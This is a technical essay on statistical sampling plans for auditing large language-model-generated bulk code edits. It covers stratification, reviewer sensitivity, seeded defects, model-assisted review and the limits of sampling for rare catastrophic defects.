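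For audits of European Union spending, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023) lets auditors base the expected error on a pilot sample, past data or professional judgement. Assumed defect rates for edits can come from the same sources, but a small pilot is of little use when defects are rare. If the plain calls have a 0.2% defect rate, a pilot of 50 will contain no defects 90% of the time, and putting a rate of zero into Neyman's formula would leave 8,000 sites uninspected. A cautious guess is better. It needn't be very accurate, because the formula uses the square root of the rate, so a guess four times too high only doubles the stratum's weight.

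### Allocation for an estimate or for a verdict

Neyman allocation is designed for estimating a rate. A team that wants to accept or reject the lot should use it more carefully, because sampling-plan tables assume that every site has the same chance of selection.

Suppose the team reads 300 edits and accepts the hypothetical lot only if none is defective. If the assumed rates are right, the lot has 56 defects and passes 2% of the time under Neyman allocation, against 18% with a simple random sample. If the rates are wrong and the lot has 100 defects, all in plain calls, it passes 11% of the time instead of just under 5%, because Neyman allocation has moved 66 inspections away from that code.

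Proportional allocation avoids this problem by inspecting every stratum at the same rate, so a wrong guess about where the defects are cannot leave any stratum under-sampled. With c = 0, it protects almost exactly as well as a simple random sample, or better. It is the safer choice for judging a first bulk edit, when the team knows little about where its model fails.

### Reading all the payment and login edits

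Neyman allocation assigns five inspections to the 50 payment and login sites. This is correct in terms of variance because the 50 sites are half a percent of the lot. Even if every one were wrong, the overall defect rate would rise by less than half a percentage point.

It is also a poor way to protect customers' money. If two of the 50 edits are wrong, a sample of five will miss both 81% of the time. The formula also gives a defect that breaks a login page the same importance as one that breaks a log message.

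Auditors of company accounts treat some items separately for this reason. The PCAOB tells them to examine individually any item for which they can't justify accepting the risk of sampling. These items are not part of the population being sampled. The auditor projects the errors in the sample onto that population, then adds the errors found in the items examined individually. In the PCAOB's example, a sample of 50 items out of 1,000 contains overstatements of $3,000, which projects to $60,000 across all 1,000.

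Reading all 50 sites in the hypothetical lot's smallest stratum, instead of five, takes 45 more inspections, or less than four hours at five minutes each. If the team doesn't have the time, it can keep the total at 300 and divide the remaining 250 inspections among the other strata in Neyman's proportions, as 148, 62 and 40. The standard error then rises from 0.35 to 0.38 percentage points, which is still lower than that of a simple random sample of 300. To reach a verdict on the lot, the team could read the 50 and take a proportional sample of 293 from the other 9,950 sites. If that sample has no defects, the team can exclude a 1% defect rate among the 9,950 with 95% confidence.

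### The price of a guarantee for every stratum

A lot can pass with a low overall defect rate even if one stratum has a high rate. In the hypothetical lot, the 450 concurrent edits could have a 10% defect rate and add only 0.45 percentage points to the overall rate. A team that finds this unacceptable may want to rule out a 1% defect rate in each stratum separately.

To rule out a defect rate of 1% or more in each stratum, with 95% confidence and no defects allowed, reviewers must inspect 293 plain calls, 271 error-handling sites, 202 concurrent sites, and 48 payment and login sites. A rate of 1% or more means at least five defects among the concurrent sites and at least one among the payment and login sites. The total is 814 inspections, or 68 hours of reading, compared with 294 inspections and about 25 hours for the lot as a whole. Smaller strata, like small lots, require reviewers to inspect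 a larger share of the sites.

Even then, the 95% applies to each stratum and not to all four together. If every stratum were just bad enough to count as bad, at least one would pass about 18% of the time.

Varying the limits by stratum reduces the work. Reading every payment and login edit, keeping the 1% limit for plain calls, and allowing 2% in the other two strata takes 612 inspections. Getting a separate verdict for each of the four strata is worthwhile if the team is willing to merge some and hold back others, but the effort is mostly wasted if the team intends to merge everything or nothing.

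### Sampling in proportion to consequence

Strata put sites into a few categories, but the possible harm often varies continuously. Financial auditors have a method for this, monetary-unit sampling, in which an item's chance of selection is proportional to its value. The European Commission's rules describe it for auditing projects that receive EU funds:

1. Divide the total spending by the number of items to inspect. This gives the selection interval.
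2. Audit every item worth more than the interval, and recalculate the interval for the rest.
3. Line up the remaining items, pick a random starting point in the first interval, and from there take the item that contains each successive interval's euro.

A project worth €200,000 is then twice as likely to be selected as one worth €100,000.

An edit has no price, so the team has to assign each one points for the harm a mistake there could do. Suppose a plain call gets 1 point, an error-handling site 3, a concurrent site 10, and a payment or login site 100. The hypothetical lot has 22,000 points, so 300 inspections give an interval of about 73 points. Each payment or login site has more points than that, so the reviewer reads all 50. Spreading the remaining 250 inspections over the other 17,000 points gives an interval of 68, which selects about 118 plain calls, 66 error-handling sites and 66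 concurrent sites.

A raw percentage from this sample would be badly biased towards the dangerous code. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator corrects this by counting each defect as one divided by its site's chance of selection. A plain call had one chance in 68, so a defect there counts as 68. A defect counts as about 23 in error-handling code, 6.8 in concurrent code and one in payment or login code. If the reviewer finds one defect in error-handling code, three in concurrent code and two in payment or login code, the estimate is about 45 defects in the lot. Applying the raw rate of six in 300 to the whole lot would give 200.

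The same sample gives an estimate of the total harm. Outside the fully inspected group, each defect found counts as 68 points, because a site's chance of selection was proportional to its points. Four defects at 68 points each, plus two in the fully inspected group at 100 each, give an estimate of 472 points out of 22,000.

The comparison with auditing is imperfect. An invoice for €1,000 can overstate spending by at most €1,000, but an edit at a site given 1 point can do more harm than the team expected. If a plain call turns out to delete customer records, the estimated harm will be far too low, although the estimated number of defects will still be unbiased. Teams should therefore report both estimates and set the points before drawing the sample.

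### Earlier research on grouping executions and edits

Software researchers were sampling from groups of similar cases long before language models wrote code. For programs whose runs someone has to check by hand, Andy Podgurski and colleagues recorded a profile of which parts of the program each run executed, then used cluster analysis to group runs with similar profiles. *Finding failures by cluster analysis of execution profiles* (Dickinson, Leon and Podgurski, 2001) compared ways of choosing runs to check. Sampling from the clusters was more effective at finding failures than simple random sampling, and adaptive sampling, which uses early results to decide where to look next, was the most effective. *Pursuing failure* (2001) reports that failures often have unusual profiles and form small clusters, which helps to explain these results.

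The same idea probably carries over to bulk edits. A team could replace the variable names in each edit with placeholders, group the edits that then look the same, and read at least one from every small group. But adaptive sampling is a way to find bugs. The team reads more edits where it has already found defects, so the sample has a higher share of defects than the lot. A team can use adaptive sampling after rejecting a lot, or alongside the random sample, as long as it keeps the two samples separate in its calculation.

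Tools for comparing similar edits also predate current language models. *Discovering and Representing Systematic Code Changes* (Kim and Notkin, 2009) presents LSDiff, which groups changes that follow a common pattern, wherever they are in the code. This grouping can help expose inconsistent changes. Zhang (2019), in *Leveraging Program Commonalities and Variations for Systematic Software Development and Maintenance*, objects that LSDiff works only at a coarse level and tends to produce a large number of rules.

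Zhang had helped build an alternative called Critics, which starts from an edit the reviewer selects. It turns the edit and the code it depends on into a template, which the reviewer can generalize by allowing other variable names or leaving out a surrounding statement. Critics then searches the codebase and lists the places that match. It flags a place that matches the old code but not the new, because someone either missed it or edited it differently. In one example based on a real change to 42 locations, the template exposed an edit that had swapped EXPAND and COLLAPSE, which a tired reader could easily overlook.

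In *Interactive Code Review for Systematic Changes*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2015) had 12 people review changes with both Critics and the ordinary comparison tool in Eclipse, a programming environment. With Critics, they answered questions about the changes 47.3% more correctly and in 31.9% less time. Six professionals at Salesforce who tried it on their own team's code all wanted it in their review software. Both groups were small, and nobody tested the tool on anywhere near 10,000 sites, but the gains are large enough to suggest that reviewers should read similar edits together where they can.

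An edit's similarity to other edits is limited evidence that it is correct. If the model made the same mistake almost everywhere, the wrong edits would form the largest group and the few correct ones would look like anomalies. Code elsewhere can also make one of two identical-looking edits right and the other wrong.

### Choosing strata too late or choosing too many

A team that divides the lot after seeing the results can nearly always find a group that looks clean. Suppose a simple random sample of 299 edits contains three defects that have nothing to do with any feature of the code. If the team splits the lot in half by file length, there is a one in four chance that all three defects fall on the same side. If it tries ten unrelated features that each split the lot evenly, the chance that at least one puts all three on the same side is about 94%. The team could then merge the "clean" half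 because about 150 sampled edits were correct, even though its defect rate is the same as the other half's.

The team should write down the strata and the rule for assigning sites to them before it draws the sample. It can then weight the results by the strata's known sizes, even if it draws a simple random sample from the whole lot.

Choosing the strata early doesn't make them useful. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016), which divides data by a classifier's confidence in its own predictions, notes that two standard ways of drawing the boundaries work well only if the dividing feature is strongly correlated with the quantity to be estimated. (The next section deals with automated risk scores for edits.)

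Grouping by a poorly chosen feature can make estimates less precise than not grouping at all. *CPU Simulation Using Two-Phase Stratified Sampling* (2026) estimated how fast programs run on a processor by simulating small sections of them. When it grouped sections by the blocks of code they execute, the results for about half the programs were less precise than with simple random sampling. In one case the margin of error exceeded 70%. Grouping the sections by their measured performance on another version of the processor worked much better, with most margins below 10%.

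If all four kinds of code in the hypothetical lot had the same defect rate of 0.56%, the Neyman allocation above would give a variance about 22% larger than that of a simple random sample. With proportional allocation, strata unrelated to the defect rate would barely increase the variance.

Dividing edits by every promising feature at once leaves too few inspections in each stratum. Four languages, four constructs, three levels of test coverage and three file lengths make 144 combinations, so 300 inspections allow about two each. Finding no defects in two edits rules out only defect rates above 78% for that combination, which is too weak a bound to be useful. Two is also the minimum for calculating a variance within a stratum, and the European Commission requires at least three items from each stratum that auditors sample.

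Three to six strata are probably enough for most bulk edits. Very small strata aren't worth sampling separately, much as Corchero and colleagues found that an archetype with about 20 repositories or fewer didn't justify a custom template. If mistakes in a 20-edit stratum would be serious, a reviewer can read every edit in under two hours. Otherwise the team can merge the stratum into a larger one.

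## When the inspector misses defects

Every sample size so far rests on the assumption that a reviewer who reads a wrong edit will recognise it, but in practice people overlook many. A reviewer's sensitivity, s, is the probability of recognising the defect in a defective edit. If a share p of the edits is defective and the reviewer never flags a correct edit, the reviewer reports defects at a rate of s × p. With a sensitivity of 0.6, a lot with 1% defects appears to have 0.6%.

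### Sample sizes for an imperfect reviewer

If the inspector catches 60% of defects, a true defect rate of 1% appears as 0.6%. To exclude it, the team needs 498 inspections without a reported defect instead of 299, using the formula n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − sp) with sp = 0.006. The table uses the binomial formula throughout.

| Sensitivity | Clean inspections needed to exclude 1% with 95% confidence | Chance that a lot with 1% defects passes (299, 0) |
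|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 299 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 332 | 7% |
| 0.8 | 373 | 9% |
| 0.6 | 498 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 598 | 22% |
| 0.3 | 998 | 41% |

Reading more slowly catches a larger share of defects but can make the whole audit take longer. Suppose spending ten minutes per site instead of five would raise sensitivity from 0.6 to 0.9. The slow reviewer needs 332 sites and about 55 hours, while the fast one needs 498 sites and about 42 hours. When the aim is to judge the lot as a whole, doubling the reading time saves time overall only if it nearly doubles the sensitivity. Slow reading is still right for the 50 payment and login sites in the hypothetical lot, because the aim there is to catch every defect.

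False alarms have the opposite effect. If a reviewer wrongly reports 1% of correct edits, a perfect lot passes (299, 0) only 5% of the time. A second person should therefore confirm each reported defect before it counts, which takes little time because there are few of them. (A second person who wrongly dismisses one real defect in ten lowers the overall sensitivity from 0.6 to 0.54.)

If nobody confirms the reports, the team can correct its estimate arithmetically. Let f be the share of correct edits that the reviewer reports as defective. The apparent defect rate q is then

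q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives the corrected rate:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a reviewer with s = 0.6 and f = 1% reads 1,000 sites in the hypothetical lot and reports 22 of them. The apparent rate is 2.2% and the corrected rate is 0.012/0.59, or 2.0%. About ten of the 22 reports are probably false. The standard error of the corrected rate is 0.79 percentage points, against 0.44 for a perfect inspector, so the reviewer would need to read about three times as many sites to get the same precision.

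The correction is also unreliable when defects are rare. If the false alarm rate is really 1.5%, the same 22 reports imply a defect rate of 1.2%. If the reviewer had reported only eight sites, the formula would give a negative rate, which means false alarms alone could explain the reports.

### What human reviewers find

Some of the clearest measurements come from security review, where researchers can use programs with known vulnerabilities. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) cites Edmundson and colleagues for the view that it can take several reviewers to find a vulnerability. In 2013, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven. More experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones,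 so the reviewers may have differed partly in how readily they reported a problem.

Sensitivity also depends on what the reviewer is looking for. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, found that asking developers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even when the researchers tailored it to the change and its vulnerabilities. In the hypothetical lot, a reviewer should probably get one specific instruction, such as "work out what happens here when the call fails".

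*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) covers bugs in general. It uses 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source repositories. Each task has a bug that people had confirmed and fixed, and the paper reports that human reviewers alone caught 50% of these bugs. The researchers set that figure by choosing 500 bugs that reviewers had caught before the merge and 500 that were found later, although they saw about the same split while gathering the data. The collection can't include bugs that nobody has found yet, and counting those would lower the share caught by human reviewers.

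Reviewers seem to miss more defects in large changes. *We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI*, a blog post, compares two similar projects at one software company. The average pull request grew from 232 changed lines to 817 when a model wrote the code. The post quotes a study by Smart Bear and Cisco in which no review of more than 250 lines found more than 37 defects per thousand lines, while smaller reviews often found many more. Reviewers may have missed more defects in the large changes, but those changes may also have had fewer defects per line. The post also didn't count the bugs that either project's reviewers caught, despite its subtitle, "Now We Catch Fewer Bugs".

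A sampled site is usually only a few changed lines, so inspectors in a sampling audit don't have to review very large diffs, but the work is monotonous. Code review experiments provide little evidence about the effects of this monotony because they are short. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), for example, participants reviewed four files of about 77 lines, with at most ten minutes for each, whereas inspecting 498 sites at five minutes each takes a full working week.

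Help from a language model hasn't reliably made people better inspectors. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment in which some of 29 developers started from a review by ChatGPT. They agreed with most of its points and looked mainly at the places it had mentioned. They found more low-severity problems but not significantly more high-severity ones, and were no more confident in their reviews. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026), Broccia, Arora and colleagues had 34 students look for flaws in written software requirements, with and without ChatGPT. The students detected flaws less accurately with ChatGPT and were no faster.

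Both experiments used models that are now old, and the students were novices working on prose, so neither result is a good guide to what an expert with a current model could do. The effect on attention is still a concern, because if reviewers look mainly at the places a model flags, they will tend to miss the defects it missed. In a sampling audit, the reviewer should record a verdict on each site before seeing any model's comments.

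### Running the code as inspection

Running the edited code is also a way of inspecting it. A test's sensitivity is the share of wrong edits that make it fail, and it depends heavily on the inputs. In the hypothetical lot, the new function differs from the old one only when a call fails, so a test in which every call succeeds will pass whether or not the edit handles errors correctly.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, measured how much the inputs matter. Each of their 73 tasks, published in November 2026, asks for a repair to a procedure affected by one of 60 documented changes to Python, Node.js and the database program SQLite. After one change, for example, Python's function for adding numbers returns a more accurate total, which no longer matches a business's stored totals. In the main part of the study, each repair was a choice from a menu of code fragments, so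 the researchers could run every possible repair and judge it with hidden checks. They counted how many of the wrong repairs a simpler check would have released.

With only typical inputs, the simpler check released 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one edge input, which the researchers wrote from the release note to exercise the documented change, cut this to 6.5%, so the check's sensitivity rose from 59% to about 94%. It still blocked only 1% of correct repairs. Running the old program on the old version gave the expected result for each added input, so nobody had to work out the right answer. Inputs written by GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost model, worked nearly as well. The model was given the release note but not the program, and with up to three of its inputs per task, the check released 7.0% of the wrong repairs.

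| Wrong repairs | Released on typical inputs | Released after adding the edge input |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong choices on the first menu | 41.0% | 6.5% |
| All wrong choices on a larger menu | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| Choices built to match the old output on typical inputs | 99.0% | 16.8% |
| Whole programs by gpt-oss-20b | 51.7% | 11.4% |
| Whole programs by qwen3.6 | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| Whole programs by GPT-5.6-luna | 71.3% | 48.1% |

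The first three rows are a limited guide to real edits, because each percentage is a share of the wrong choices that the researchers happened to include in the menus. When they enlarged the menu from 405 fragments to 1,491, typical inputs let through a smaller share of the wrong choices, because most of the new ones failed visibly. But the number of wrong programs that got through rose from 113 to 445.

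In the last three rows, the models wrote complete programs, which is much closer to a bulk edit. The edge input worked well on the mistakes of the two weaker models, but for GPT-5.6-luna it reduced the share of wrong programs released only from 0.713 to 0.481. That result is imprecise because it comes from just 23 wrong programs. One possible explanation is that a better model avoids the obvious mistakes, so the ones it still makes are subtle. GPT-5.6-luna also released fewer wrong repairs to begin with, 8.2% of its attempts on typical inputs against 12.0% for gpt-oss-20b and 22.6% for qwen3.6. A check that caught nine in ten of one model's mistakes may therefore not do as well on its successor's.

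For a bulk edit, the automatic checks that run before the team freezes the lot should include an edge input. In the hypothetical lot, this would be a call that fails, tested at as many of the 10,000 sites as the tests can reach. Fewer defects will then survive, but they will probably be harder for a human reviewer to see.

### Planting defects to measure sensitivity

A team can measure its reviewers by planting known defects, which is called seeding. Someone makes wrong edits in a separate copy of the code and mixes them into the list of sites without telling the reviewer which they are. The share of these that the reviewer reports is an estimate of s. The team can also measure the false alarm rate by including edits it knows to be correct. The planted edits must never reach the real codebase, and they don't count towards the lot's defects.

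If the reviewer finds 30 of 50 planted defects, the estimated detection rate is 0.6, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.45 to 0.74. A cautious team would plan for 0.45, which takes 665 clean inspections instead of 498. Spreading the planted defects over the whole job also lets the team check whether the reviewer is tiring, by comparing the detection rate on the first day with the rate on the last.

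Planted defects may be easier to find than real ones. People tend to plant mistakes they can easily imagine, and to put the whole mistake in the changed lines. Experimenters also simplify the code, as when *Same Scrutiny, More Time* removed lines that depended on other files so that participants could finish in time. In a real lot, defects that depend on other files are the ones most likely to have survived earlier checks. Planting 50 defects among 500 sites also makes defects far more common than in a good lot, which may keep the reviewer unusually alert.

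Suppose a reviewer finds 80% of the planted defects but only 40% of the real ones. The team reads 373 edits, finds no defects and, relying on the 80% figure, concludes that the defect rate is below 1%, when it has only ruled out rates above 2%. The best defects to plant are probably the model's own past mistakes, such as edits that developers had to revert, as long as they pass the same automatic checks as the edits in the lot.

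### Two reviewers and the defects they share

Two people who read the same sites independently can estimate their sensitivity without planting anything. Suppose they both read 1,000 sites in the hypothetical lot. Reviewer A finds 12 real defects, reviewer B finds ten, and six are on both lists. A found six of B's ten, so A's sensitivity is about 0.6. B found six of A's 12, so B's is about 0.5. The estimated number of defects is 12 × 10 / 6, or 20. The reviewers found 16 different ones between them, so they probably missed four.

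This works only if the defects one reviewer misses are no harder than average for the other to find, but some defects are hard for everyone. Suppose ten of the 20 defects are easy and each reviewer finds 90% of them, while the other ten are hard and each reviewer finds 10%. Each reviewer then finds ten defects on average, and about eight are on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 12 instead of 20, and a sensitivity of 0.82 instead of 0.5.

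Chen and colleagues' data contain a real example of this, with two sets of test inputs in place of two reviewers. Of 297 wrong programs designed to look right, 31 passed the researchers' edge inputs, 24 passed GPT-5.6-luna's inputs, and ten passed both. Applying the two-reviewer formula to the programs each set caught gives an estimated total of 288 wrong programs. The two sets together caught 287, so by this estimate they missed one, but they actually missed ten.

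Double review is also an inefficient way to judge a lot. Two independent reviewers, each with a sensitivity of 0.6, would together catch 84% of defects and need 356 clean sites to exclude a 1% defect rate. That takes 712 readings, compared with 498 if one reviewer reads each site. The team can have a second person read only part of the sample to estimate reviewer sensitivity, and keep full double review for the payment and login sites.

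### Models as reviewers

A language model can read all 10,000 edits, which no team wants to do by hand. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, the best agent, running Claude Opus 5, identified the known bug in its first five comments in 71.9% of the tasks, up from 47.7% for the best agent five months earlier. It caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those found later. Together, the human reviewers and the agent caught 82.1%. Like the figure for human reviewers alone, this depends on the benchmark's even split between the two groups of bugs.

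A review took about ten minutes and cost $2.97. At that price, reviewing each of the 500 files in the hypothetical lot would cost about $1,500. This holds only if the files are as easy as the benchmark's. The agents' results fell by up to 25.5% on one large company's private code. The odds of detection were 2.6 times as high when the bug was visible in the diff, and such bugs made up 46% of the public tasks but only 23% of the private ones. Larger diffs also made detection less likely.

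Every task in the benchmark had a bug, so it doesn't measure how often the agents would flag correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models systematically overcorrected when they judged whether code met its requirements without running tests. The paper links this bias to prompts that ask for explanations and fixes, so a team that rewords its prompt can't assume the false alarm rate will stay the same.

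Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026), in *Two Truths and A Lie?*, measured both kinds of error on engineering requirements. The best Anthropic model they tested found a median of 47% of the problems experts had identified and wrongly flagged 11% of the items without a problem. Bulk edits may be easier to judge than requirements, but if the same rates applied to the hypothetical lot with 200 defects, the model would flag 94 defects and 1,078 correct edits, so 92% of its flags would be false.

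Splitting an inspection among several models can also make it miss more defects. Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, planted contradictions between distant sections of long documents. In one test, a single agent that read everything detected 87.5% of them. When five agents each read some of the sections and their reports were merged, detection fell to 15.0%. An agent that sees only one file of a bulk edit will have the same difficulty detecting a mistake that depends on another file, unless it can search the rest of the code.

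### Sampling the edits that the model did not flag

Suppose an automated reviewer flags 180 edits in the hypothetical lot, and 140 of the 200 defects are among them. People read the 180 edits, repair the 140 defects and dismiss the other 40 flags. They still don't know how many defects remain in the other 9,820 edits. There are 60, but the flags would look the same if there were 600.

The team can check the unflagged edits with an elusion test, as it did earlier for missed sites. In legal document review, the null set is the documents that a search leaves out, and the elusion rate is the share of them that are relevant. In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2021), the plaintiffs asked for a random sample of the null set. The defendants preferred to discuss further searches only if the other side reasonably believed that documents were missing. A team that follows the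 defendants' approach and rereads unflagged edits only when someone suspects a defect will miss the defects that nobody suspects.

Suppose a random sample of 500 of the 9,820 edits in the null set contains three defects. The elusion rate is then 0.6%, or about 59 defects in the whole set, so the automated reviewer caught 140 of roughly 199 defects, a sensitivity of 70%. But the null set could plausibly hold anywhere from 12 to 171 defects, which puts the sensitivity between 45% and 92%.

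ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate how much a search has found, and recommends also sampling the documents that people have already reviewed. In the bulk edit, a tired reader might have dismissed some correct flags. The protocol in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018) includes a check for this kind of mistake. According to ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost in re Broiler Chicken*, an expert judges 500 documents that reviewers marked relevant, 500 that they marked irrelevant and 2,000 that nobody had reviewed, all mixed together so that the expert doesn't know which is which. A team could mix confirmed defects, dismissed flags and unflagged edits in the same way.

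### Prediction-powered estimates

The team can also draw its human sample from the whole lot and use the automated verdicts to make the estimate more precise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a general method for this. For an average, such as a defect rate, it is the same as the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians already used. Let F be the number of edits that the model flags in the whole lot of N, and suppose that people read a random n edits, of which the model flagged m and people find x defective. The estimate is

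p̂ = F/N + (x − m)/n

The first term is the share of edits in the lot that the model flags, and the second corrects it by adding the defect rate people find in the sample minus the rate the model flags there. For example, the model flags 180 edits in the hypothetical lot, or 1.8%. People read 500 randomly chosen edits and find 13 defects, ten of which the model flagged. The model also flagged two correct edits in the sample, so m is 12. The estimate is 1.8% + (13 − 12)/500, or 2.0%.

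The human sample alone would have given 13/500, or 2.6%. The sample happened to include 12 flagged edits when nine would be typical, and the method adjusts for that. It also narrows the approximate 95% interval from 1.2–4.0% to 1.1–2.9%, though the new interval is rough because people and the model disagreed on only five edits in the sample.

Too many false alarms can make this estimate worse than the human sample alone. A later version therefore multiplies the automated verdicts by a weight λ:

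p̂ = x/n + λ × (F/N − m/n)

If λ is 1, this is the original formula, and if λ is 0, it uses only the human verdicts. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model's verdicts are biased, and that with a suitable λ it is never less precise than the human sample alone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that with the best λ, the share of human inspections saved is about R², the squared correlation between the automated and human verdicts. The table applies this formula to the hypothetical lot.

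| Defects in the hypothetical lot | Defects flagged | Correct edits flagged | Human inspections saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 140 | 0 | 70% |
| 200 | 140 | 40 | 54% |
| 200 | 140 | 160 | 31% |
| 200 | 94 | 1,078 | 2% |
| 20 | 14 | 40 | 18% |

The fourth row uses the error rates from *Two Truths and A Lie?*. The reviewer in the last row is as accurate as the one in the second row, but most of its flags are false because there are so few defects.

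If the flags are few and mostly right, the team may do better by reading them all. Reading the 180 flagged edits and a random 320 of the others also takes 500 inspections. The standard error is about 0.42 percentage points, almost the same as for the weighted estimate, and the team can also repair 140 defects.

None of these methods corrects for the defects reviewers miss, because they all treat the human verdict as the truth. If the reviewers have a sensitivity of 0.6 and raise no false alarms, the team still has to divide the estimate by 0.6.

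The saving also applies to estimating a rate, but it mostly disappears when the team wants to rule out a small number of remaining defects. Suppose the lot has 20 defects and the model misses six. A random sample of 500 edits will include none of those six about 74% of the time. The sample then contains no evidence of misses, and the interval from the formula can be far too narrow. By the rule of three, finding no missed defects in 500 inspections gives an upper limit of 0.6%, or 60 missed defects in the lot. Finding no defects in 500 inspections without the model would give the same limit.

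A plan that accepts or rejects the lot has the same limit. Ruling out a 1% defect rate among the unflagged edits takes just under 300 clean inspections, about as many as for the original lot, in addition to inspecting the 180 flagged edits. The automated reviewer does improve the lot that began with 200 defects. After the repairs, that lot passes such a sample about 16% of the time, instead of 0.2%, but it still has 60 defects.

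A team could reduce the human sample if it knew that the model's misses were independent of each other. In that case, even a model with a sensitivity of only 0.1 would have a 0.9¹⁰⁰ chance, or about one in 38,000, of missing every defect in a lot with 100 defects. But a single blind spot can make the model miss all 100, particularly if it shares a misunderstanding with the model that wrote the edits, or if someone has disguised the defects so that it misses them. A random human sample can still find such defects if people can recognise them.

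## Defects too rare for a sample to find

A reviewer who recognises every defect still can't report one outside the sample. This matters little with a limit of 1%, because 294 random edits from the hypothetical lot will nearly always include at least one of 100 defects. The reviewer has to read a quarter of the lot to have the same chance of finding one when the limit is ten defects, and nearly all of it when the limit is one.

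Suppose the reviewer reads a share f of the lot. Each defect has a 1 − f chance of being outside the sample, so the chance that all D defects are outside it is close to (1 − f)ᴰ. Setting this equal to β, the risk the team tolerates, gives f = 1 − β^(1/D). Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, refined this for election officials who have only a pocket calculator:

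n = (N − (D − 1)/2) × (1 − β^(1/D))

The formula provably never gives too small a sample, and in tests on lots of up to 10,000 it was never more than one too large. The table applies it with β at 5% and no defects allowed in the sample, and assumes five minutes of reading per site.

| Defects to rule out in the hypothetical lot | Defect rate | Clean inspections needed | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|
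| 100 | 1% | 294 | 25 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 581 | 48 |
| 20 | 0.2% | 1,390 | 116 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2,588 | 216 |
| 5 | 0.05% | 4,507 | 376 |
| 2 | 0.02% | 7,764 | 647 |
| 1 | 0.01% | 9,500 | 792 |

Ruling out ten defects takes one person more than five weeks, and ruling out a single defect takes about 20 weeks, only 42 hours less than reading everything. (The rule of three, which ignores lot size, would ask for 30,000 inspections in the last row.)

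Auditors using these samples will also reject very good lots. A lot with five defects, half the limit, fails the 2,588-edit plan 78% of the time. Allowing one defect in the sample would help, but would raise the sample size to about 3,940 edits.

The smallest limits are unattainable when the reviewer misses some defects. If the reviewer catches 60% of defects, ruling out ten takes about 4,300 clean inspections. A single reading can't rule out three, because a reviewer who reads all 10,000 edits will still miss all three 6.4% of the time.

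### Few bad edits or no catastrophic edit

Aslam and colleagues say that finding out whether any fraud occurred would mean testing every precinct. Their method can test fewer because it only has to detect enough fraud to overturn the winning margin. In a county with 400 precincts and a margin of 1%, they assume that nobody would dare to change more than 20% of the votes in a precinct. Someone would then have to corrupt at least ten precincts to change the winner, and finding no fraud in a sample of 103 is enough to rule that out with 95% confidence. Fraud in nine precincts would still be serious, but it would not change the winner.

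The method becomes impractical when the margin is tiny. *Auditing Australian Senate Ballots* (2016) calculates that, at an error rate of 0.02%, finding no errors in 2,000 ballots would still leave a risk of 67%. By the same formula, reducing the risk to 5% would take about 15,000 ballots.

A team can tolerate a few dozen ordinary defects in a bulk edit and repair them after the merge, but it can't tolerate even one edit that deletes customer records. A sample of 299 edits with no defects supports the claim that at most 1% of all the edits are wrong, but not the claim that none is catastrophic.

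The plan (299, 0) can reject a less harmful lot more often than a more harmful one, because it counts defects without weighing the damage they do. Suppose the hypothetical lot has ten defects. Nine of them take 500 minutes each to trace and repair, or 75 hours in total. The tenth deletes customer records and does damage equivalent to 10,000 hours of work. The plan passes this lot 74% of the time, as it should, because the defect rate is only a tenth of the limit. A second lot has 100 ordinary defects, which would take 833 hours to repair, and the plan rejects it 95% of the time. If full reading repairs everything in a rejected lot, the average loss from escaped defects is about 7,400 hours for the first lot and 39 hours for the second.

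A larger random sample is a poor remedy. Suppose the team thinks there is a 10% chance that one such edit is somewhere in the lot, but has no idea where. The expected loss is 1,000 hours. If the bad edit exists, each random edit the reviewer reads has a one in 10,000 chance of being it, so five minutes spent reading an edit lowers the expected loss by six minutes. This is equally true of the first edit and the last, so for this purpose the team should read either all of them or none. If the chance were 5%, reading even one edit would take more time than it saved. Reading every payment and login edit is a better use of time because a catastrophic mistake is more likely there than in a random edit.

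### Better models leave less to find

Improving the model or the tests makes the codebase safer but the audit less informative. If the defects in the hypothetical lot fall from 200 to ten, the average number in a sample of 299 falls from six to 0.3. Most samples will then contain no defects, and the team will have little idea whether the lot has ten defects, one or none.

The remaining defects will probably also be harder to recognise. If a reviewer's sensitivity falls from 0.6 to 0.3 as the number of defects falls from 200 to ten, the sample needed for a 95% chance of reporting at least one defect grows from about 250 edits to about 8,600. With sensitivity constant at 0.6, it would grow to about 4,300.

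Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe a similar effect in debugging. Programmers find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the rarer ones remain. In one command and control system, after 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

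Those figures come from running programs, and reading edits may give different results. The closest evidence for edits comes from a small set of wrong programs written by GPT-5.6-luna, which Chen and colleagues' edge inputs often failed to catch.

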